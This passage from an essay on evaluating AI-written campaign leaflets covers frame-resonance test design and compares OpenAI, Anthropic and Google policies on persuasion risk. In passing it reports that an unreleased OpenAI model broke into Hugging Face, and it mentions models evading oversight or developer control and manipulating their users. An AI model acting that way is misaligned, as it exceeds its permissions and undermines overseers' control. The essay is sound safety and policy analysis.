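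The next test measures whether the writers can fit new events into the frame. The council might cancel the refurbishment of its offices but still close the library, which would take away the campaign's most visible evidence. Or it might offer to keep the building open two afternoons a week with volunteers, which some supporters would call a victory. Each writer has one day to respond to the news. Coders then check whether the new leaflet addresses the event, is consistent with the earlier leaflets and explains any change in demands. A model would fail if its leaflet about the offer was excellent but inconsistent with last month's leaflet about who was to blame.

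The evaluators can't invent news for real residents, but they could present an event openly as hypothetical or wait for the council to act. A hypothetical event is easier to schedule, but residents may care less about it.

The last test of persistence is retelling, since most people will hear about a campaign from someone they know. *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2020) argues that some media stories pass strongly from person to person while others soon disappear partly because of how well their frames fit people's cognitive biases. In the library example, one resident reads a leaflet and records a spoken account of it. A second hears only the recording and makes another, and so on through five people. Coders count the components left at each step.

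Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a similar test with models. In one of their texts, an invented news report about a city renovating its libraries, they marked 26 details. They then had a model pass the report on 100 times, showing it only the previous version each time. An average of 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while evidence and expressions of doubt dropped out.

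If residents' retellings followed the same pattern, they might still name the council but leave out the costed plan to shorten opening hours, passing on the complaint without the remedy. But people may keep different details than models do. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's other chains, emotional texts became calmer, while an angry resident might well make a text more emotional.

This kind of chain also forces everyone to pass the story on, so the evaluators should ask some readers whether they mentioned the library to anyone during the week, and what they said. Their answers will be less reliable than recordings, but they show whether people chose to talk about it.

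### Refusals and weak instructions

A model can do badly because it lacks the skill, because it refuses the task, or because the evaluators asked for the wrong thing. These causes have different implications, but an average that counts refusals as bad leaflets would hide which one applies. Evaluators should report how often the model refused or wrote something much milder than they requested, and then score the leaflets it did write.

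Few models are likely to refuse to defend a library, so this task is useful for testing skill but not safeguards. Safeguards can also weaken a model's performance without causing it to refuse. Google DeepMind's model had less influence on health choices than on policy or investments, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made its conversations less engaging. They also note that the written material used for comparison was unusually effective in the health task, so safeguards may not be the main reason.

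Weak instructions are easier to fix. Before their eight-week study, Velez and colleagues replayed the openings of real conversations to see how often their chatbot would bring up basic income. With their first instructions, it argued for the policy in 8 of 40 conversations (20%) and against it in only 2 (5%). If they had used those instructions in the study, they might have concluded that the model was bad at arguing against basic income when it had rarely done so. They had a program revise the wording repeatedly, and in a new sample of 100 conversations the chatbot argued for the policy in 30% and against it in 23%.

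The evaluators of the library campaign should put similar effort into the model. They should try several instructions, let it search the council's records and give it comments from test readers. They should do this with towns outside the final test, because instructions tuned to one town's residents may not work elsewhere. They should give the organizers the same feedback and a comparable amount of time. When they publish the final results, they should report how much effort went into each side, since a poor score after an hour of work on the instructions is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

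One risk of this work is that leaflets labelled by how many people each one moved to act would be useful for training a more persuasive model. Partly for this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their conversations and published the measurements and a small set of examples. The library evaluators could do the same. Their subject is harmless, but a model might apply what it learned from the leaflets to other causes.

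### Cost, consent and debriefing

Paying participants in the full test would cost roughly £75,000 for one audience, assuming about 2,070 people start in each of four groups and each is paid £12 an hour for 45 minutes. Organizers, coders and fact-checkers would add to this, and recruiting participants could cost more than paying them. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters to get 3,160 people into their experiment.

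Evaluators can save money by running the test in stages. They can first drop leaflets that coders find inconsistent or false, then measure uptake with 200 readers per leaflet. They can then run the large test of action only if the early results leave its outcome in doubt. A model could do a first round of coding if people check its accuracy on each question. Simulated residents can't replace the panel, because nobody has shown that they prefer the same leaflets as real residents.

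The participants must agree to take part, which the people on ChangeMyView did not. They don't need to know which leaflet is under test, but they should know that they may read material intended to persuade them. Velez and colleagues said this on their consent form. The warning may make readers more sceptical and so lower every leaflet's score, but it should affect all the groups about equally. In the retelling test, everyone in the chain should be a participant, so recordings should not be sent to people's friends.

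At the end, the evaluators should explain who wrote each leaflet, what the test was for and what the council says in its defence. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure they understood. Such a debrief would be especially important after eight weeks, when residents might have forgotten where they first heard a claim.

A resident might sign a real petition because of a leaflet, then regret it after learning that a model wrote the leaflet for an experiment. The evaluators could hold the signatures until after the debriefing and submit only those that people confirm, while still counting all the original signatures as the result. An invented petition would avoid this problem, but it would require deceiving people about a decision that affects their town.

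The experiment could also change what happens to a library. If the council vote is close, 50 extra people in the public gallery might affect the result, and residents who wanted the money spent on something else never agreed to an experiment that worked against them. An independent ethics board should decide whether the test can run before a vote. It would be safer to limit the number of participants in each town and give half of them leaflets for the council's side, which would also show whether a model can frame both positions equally well. The safest choice is to wait until after the vote, but then the evaluators could not measure attendance at the meeting where the council decides.

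### Why a single score would mislead

The results are better reported separately than averaged into one resonance score, because nobody knows what weights to use. Equal weights would treat frame consistency, which has hardly been tested, as if it mattered as much as experiential fit.

An average also hides failures that the other results can't make up for. Suppose residents recognize every detail in a leaflet, know its story and share its values, but don't trust the person who signed it. The leaflet's average across the six criteria could still be high, but the campaign wouldn't mobilize them until it found a speaker they trusted.

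The outcomes are just as hard to combine. A model's leaflets might have the highest uptake, while the organizers' leaflets bring more people to the meeting. Which is better depends on whether the campaign needs neighbours to talk or people to attend. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue for reporting a profile of results, since a single number from their own experiments would not have shown how much the model's influence varied between subjects and countries.

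Even uptake on its own can mislead when it is averaged across several audiences. An overall figure of 15% could mean 15% in every group, or 25% among the older families and 5% in an equally large group on the new estate. In the second case, the leaflet works well for the older families, but the campaigners need to write another one for the new estate.

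## Whether resonance tests belong in dangerous-capability testing

Suppose a company ran the library test and found that its new model wrote leaflets as well as an experienced organizer does. It would still have to decide whether this should affect the model's release. The largest AI companies publish policies that list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. These policies don't cover frame resonance. The closest risks they list are persuasion and harmful manipulation, and the companies disagree about whether to include even those.

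### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for catastrophic risks. The framework covered four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI rated each from low to critical. According to Fortune (2025), it had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", so under the policy it could have had to withhold a model for being too persuasive.

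The critical level for persuasion was very high. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its definition as a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest. This covers action as well as opinion, but a movement doesn't need to convince nearly everyone. A narrative that brought one in a thousand people in a city of a million onto the streets would produce a crowd of 1,000 and still be far below the critical level.

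The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) no longer tracks persuasion. It tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

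OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria, but did not explain which ones they failed. It also argued that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

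Fortune reported that experts were split over the new version as a whole, and that some praised its clearer categories. Mowshowitz found the argument about persuasion unconvincing. He agreed that society also has to respond to AI persuasion, but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

He also objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category. Research categories cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria. A capability can qualify because it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better measurements for these capabilities, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. If OpenAI's difficulty was that nobody could connect a persuasion score to severe harm, that was a good reason to make persuasion a research category. The company did say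 it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, so it may have given up a public commitment more than the research itself.

OpenAI is now revising the framework again, for unrelated reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The changes OpenAI has described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and none would bring persuasion back. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

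### Manipulation as a legal category

Harmful manipulation has meanwhile entered OpenAI's policies through the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although doing so is not conclusive proof. The Code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of human behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

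OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with the Code and with California law. Its definition of harmful manipulation is close to the Code's and includes influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI (2026) says its management of the most serious risks is still based on the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion.

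Anthropic's policies are similarly split. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do to its users. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its rules for users and its research on societal impacts. But it describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as assessing harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control.

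Both companies therefore cover manipulation in their documents for regulators but leave it out of the policies that set out their own priorities. The EU Code is probably a better explanation for this than American law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

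A model that writes a narrative for a human organizer does none of these things, so SB 53 doesn't appear to cover it, even if the narrative led to a deadly riot. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also about mass casualties and very large losses from weapons or from models acting on their own, so it probably doesn't cover persuasive political writing either.

### Google's exploratory threshold

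Of the three companies, only Google includes manipulation in its main safety policy. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate.

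Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It also recommends against costly measures to protect such a model from theft, arguing that manipulation does its harm more slowly than other misuse and that society can defend itself. The library dispute illustrates both points, since the council has three weeks to answer the leaflet and can do so in a local paper. These arguments are less reassuring in a country where the government controls the newspapers, or where a rumour could lead to violence the same night.

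Google's threshold refers to changes in beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries fit this description well, because they measured what people did after a conversation. The wording leaves a gap for movements, however, since most people who read a campaign's leaflet never interact with the model that wrote it. Read literally, it would allow a model to write the founding texts of a violent movement without reaching the threshold, as long as the model was not unusually persuasive in conversation.

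In this version, Google also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one for weapons and another for models that might evade oversight, but none for manipulation. A model that could help start local riots, but nothing larger, might therefore trigger no response under this policy. Google says it may add lower thresholds for other risks later.

### What current tests could miss

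Changes of opinion did not reliably predict signatures in the petition experiments, so a company that measured only opinions could overlook a model that is unusually good at getting supporters to act. But the company could fix this by adding a petition to an ordinary persuasion test. A full resonance test is worth the extra work only if it predicts something that signatures don't, such as whether people will bring their neighbours to a meeting, and nobody has tested whether it does.

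Researchers also usually treat participants as individuals and report averages, but a political narrative would do the most harm by leading people to act together. Suppose a model writes a story that blames a series of fires on the families on the new estate. If one reader in a thousand joins a mob, average attitudes may hardly change. By the formula used for the library leaflets, evaluators would need about 8,000 people per group to detect an effect this small, even if nobody in the control group joined. No ethics board would approve a study that invited people to join a mob.

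Evaluators could instead take a harmless narrative, such as a call to save a library, and measure whether people repeat it to one another and expect others to act on it. Attitude surveys miss these steps towards collective action. But evaluators would have to assume that a model that can mobilize people to save a library could mobilize them equally well to riot. That is doubtful, because safety training may make the model write less effectively about violence, and most people have strong reasons not to riot.

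A better reason to measure resonance now is to have a baseline for later models. Without repeated measurements, the researchers in the petition experiments would not have found that the factual instruction had a larger effect with newer models. A company can measure how much its models have improved at programming by giving an old model today's test, if it still has the old model. It can't do the same for resonance, because it can't test the old model on the audience of 2026. By 2028, readers may have become more suspicious of smooth political writing, or more used to taking advice from chatbots.

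University researchers are already collecting this kind of baseline, and for harmless subjects such as the library, they can do it about as well as companies. Companies have an advantage on subjects that models are trained to avoid, because they can test versions that rarely refuse, as OpenAI does for its tracked risks. They can also test a model before its release, which outsiders can do only by invitation.

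### Honest movements need resonance too

Evaluators can't use a resonance score to tell manipulation from ordinary political skill. The library campaign would want its leaflet to fit residents' lives and values even if every word in it were true. A company that treated a high score as a sign of danger would be treating a central skill of successful civil rights organizers as a hazard.

Defenders of testing can point to biology, where the same knowledge can help one person develop a vaccine and another make a weapon. OpenAI describes the capabilities it tracks as dual-use and tests for them anyway. This is a good answer to the objection as far as measurement is concerned, since researchers can measure what a model can do without assuming that people will misuse it.

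The comparison with biological risks is much weaker for safeguards. A company can block a fairly narrow set of requests about dangerous pathogens, and most biologists will rarely notice. Requests for resonant frames can't be isolated in the same way. A model that avoided such frames would be less useful to extremists, but also to tenants with a bad landlord. A company can make its model refuse to invent speakers, fabricate evidence or call for violence without using a resonance score.

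The companies' definitions don't resolve the problem. OpenAI's includes coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Almost every movement is a coordinated campaign to change public opinion, so whether the definition applies depends on what counts as manipulation. The definition in Google DeepMind's experiments is clearer because it depends on the effect on people's reasoning. By that definition, an honest leaflet about the Saturday queue for the computers isn't manipulation, however many people it mobilizes.

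Someone in the company would have to make these judgements, which would often be political. OpenAI's policy already prohibits using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Taken literally, this policy would stop the library campaigners from asking ChatGPT for a leaflet to lobby the council. A general ban like this at least treats all causes alike, but it does more harm to groups that can't pay a writer.

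If evaluators used a local dispute and had the model argue both sides, a company wouldn't have to decide which causes are harmful. An independent body could also run the test. A university would be better than a government agency, because a government has an interest in learning which narratives mobilize its opponents.

The results could also help propagandists. Even if the evaluators keep the leaflets private so that outsiders can't train a more persuasive model on them, a public ranking would show propagandists which model to use. The evaluators can limit what they give companies to total scores, which are much harder to train a model on. But a company that runs the test itself will have all the details, and its customers may be willing to pay for a model that writes better campaign material. This is another reason to have someone else run the test.

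### Whether reach makes the skill irrelevant

In the covert operations that OpenAI exposed, it seemed to matter much more where a text appeared than how well a model had written it. An evaluator might therefore reasonably ignore resonance and watch how material spreads.

A politician or preacher who already has a million followers could use a resonant narrative immediately. But someone with that many followers can usually hire speechwriters, so a model adds less than it first appears to.

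The cases between these two are more worrying. A political party may have millions of phone numbers but too few volunteers to call everyone, while a model could hold all of those conversations. A small group may need only the few hundred people it can already reach through a neighbourhood chat. Neither needs a viral post. Evaluators would learn more about these cases from tests that include conversations and small local audiences than from a contest to write the best leaflet.

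### OpenAI's five criteria applied to resonance

OpenAI did not show how it applied its criteria to persuasion, but we can apply them to resonance.

A risk is plausible if evaluators can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Resonance meets this criterion because propaganda has contributed to mass killing before. In Rwanda in 1994, the radio station RTLM urged its Hutu listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours. A model without effective safeguards could write such broadcasts and adapt them to the grievances and stories of each district.

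A risk is measurable only if tests can closely track the potential for severe harm. Evaluators could measure what readers repeat and whether they come to a meeting, but nobody knows how much a higher score would increase the chance of mass violence. OpenAI divides the development of a biological weapon into five stages, from idea to release, and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each one, but violent movements don't follow a fixed sequence of stages.

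A threshold could avoid this problem by comparing a model's users with human experts instead of trying to predict deaths. OpenAI's biology threshold is partly of this kind, since it depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The equivalent threshold for resonance would be met if residents with no campaigning experience, using a model, brought out as many people as experienced organizers do. Evaluators could measure that, but the criterion is only half met, because a novice who can organize a well-attended meeting is not close to causing a catastrophe, unlike one who can make a known pathogen.

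Most political harm isn't severe by OpenAI's definition. A dishonest campaign could decide a national election without killing anyone or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Resonance therefore meets this criterion only in extreme cases, such as mass violence or a civil war. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which a deadly riot could reach. People who think losing fair elections is as bad as a huge financial loss can reasonably object to how OpenAI defines severe harm.

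OpenAI counts a risk as net new if the outcome was impossible with the tools available in about 2021, or was impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Resonance seems not to meet the first condition, because people have started mass movements and incited massacres for centuries. But a person with no organization who started a mass movement with a model's help would meet the second. There is no documented case of this. The spiral communities and the campaign to save GPT-4o come closest, but in neither did someone use a model to mobilize an audience chosen in advance. A test in which inexperienced residents use a model would be one of the best ways to find out whether such a case is becoming possible.

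The last criterion is the hardest to apply. OpenAI requires that the outcome's severe harm either be felt immediately once the outcome happens or be impossible to prevent with feasible measures. Resonance meets this criterion if the outcome is a massacre, because the deaths are immediate and permanent even if the movement took a year to grow. It doesn't if the outcome is the spread of the narrative, because opponents have time to respond and most of the attitude change in experiments faded within months. Google's point about slower harm supports treating the spread of the narrative as the outcome. Treating the massacre as the outcome is closer to OpenAI's wording, but then almost anything that kills thousands of people would meet the criterion.

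OpenAI tracks only risks that meet all five criteria, so it has good reason to leave resonance off its main list. Resonance fits the research list much better, because the main things missing are a reliable measurement and evidence that models make something new possible.

### What a company could do with the results

A company has at least four options, so it doesn't have to choose between blocking a model's release and ignoring resonance. Some of the options work well together.

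| Option | Closest current practice | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release threshold | Google's exploratory level for manipulation | A dangerous ability before the public can use it | Nobody knows where to set it |
| Tracked measure without a threshold | Researchers repeating the petition experiment with newer models | Changes from one model to the next | A company can ignore the result |
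| Societal-impact research | Anthropic's research outside its scaling policy | Effects on groups and over long periods | Results may come long after release |
| Monitoring after release | OpenAI's preferred approach to manipulation | Actual misuse | It misses models that run outside the company's services |

A release threshold would be hard to apply even if everyone agreed on the number. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up. A resonance test needs human readers, and the version that checks whether a frame lasts takes eight weeks. Google could manage this more easily, because its rules call for repeating the full assessment only when a new version is substantially more capable.

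It would be a mistake to adopt a release threshold for resonance now. A company whose model exceeds a biology threshold can add filters for dangerous requests, but one whose model exceeded a resonance threshold would have to make the model worse at political writing in general or hold it back indefinitely, based on a score that nobody has connected to severe harm.

A tracked measure without a threshold is the most promising option at the moment. Evaluators would repeat the same test on each major model and publish the trend, without the obligations that come with OpenAI's tracked categories and Google's tracked levels. A modest version could use 200 readers per leaflet and a real petition, without the long follow-up. If evaluators included the same leaflets by human organizers every time, they could also see whether the audience had changed. If a new model's leaflets do better than the last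 model's, but the human leaflets gain by just as much, the readers have probably become easier to move, and the new model may be no better than its predecessor.

Publishing a trend doesn't force a company to act on it, so the evaluators should say in advance what result would justify a closer look. One such result could be that inexperienced residents with a model get as many people to a meeting as experienced organizers do. To be worrying, this should hold for several audiences, even after opponents have replied. It would then be evidence of something net new and would justify developing a detailed threat model and reconsidering a threshold, though it wouldn't show that severe harm was likely.

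Societal-impact researchers are better placed to find out whether the scores predict real-world effects. They could follow real campaigns that use models, with the campaigners' consent, and see whether the leaflets that did well in tests also mobilized people. They can also study what happens when both sides of a dispute use the same model, which dangerous-capability tests would normally leave out. Their work doesn't have to finish before a release date. But a company that treats the subject only as research can drop it when money or attention runs short, and may never produce comparable measurements.

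OpenAI's case for monitoring after release is strong for covert operations. Its investigators could look up how far the tweets written for the Rybar network had spread, which no test before release would have shown. Monitoring is much less useful for an open movement. The library campaigners and a group spreading lies about the council might send ChatGPT almost identical requests. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to examine its users' ordinary political activity. Investigators can avoid much of this intrusion by looking for signs of deception, such as one person posing as many, but they would then miss a dangerous movement whose members use their own names.

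Monitoring also depends on the model staying on the company's servers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can run the model on their own computers and, Google notes, may be able to remove its safeguards. The company could no longer see what people asked the model to write, or withdraw it if a movement began to use it for violence. A company that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has much more reason to test for resonance first.
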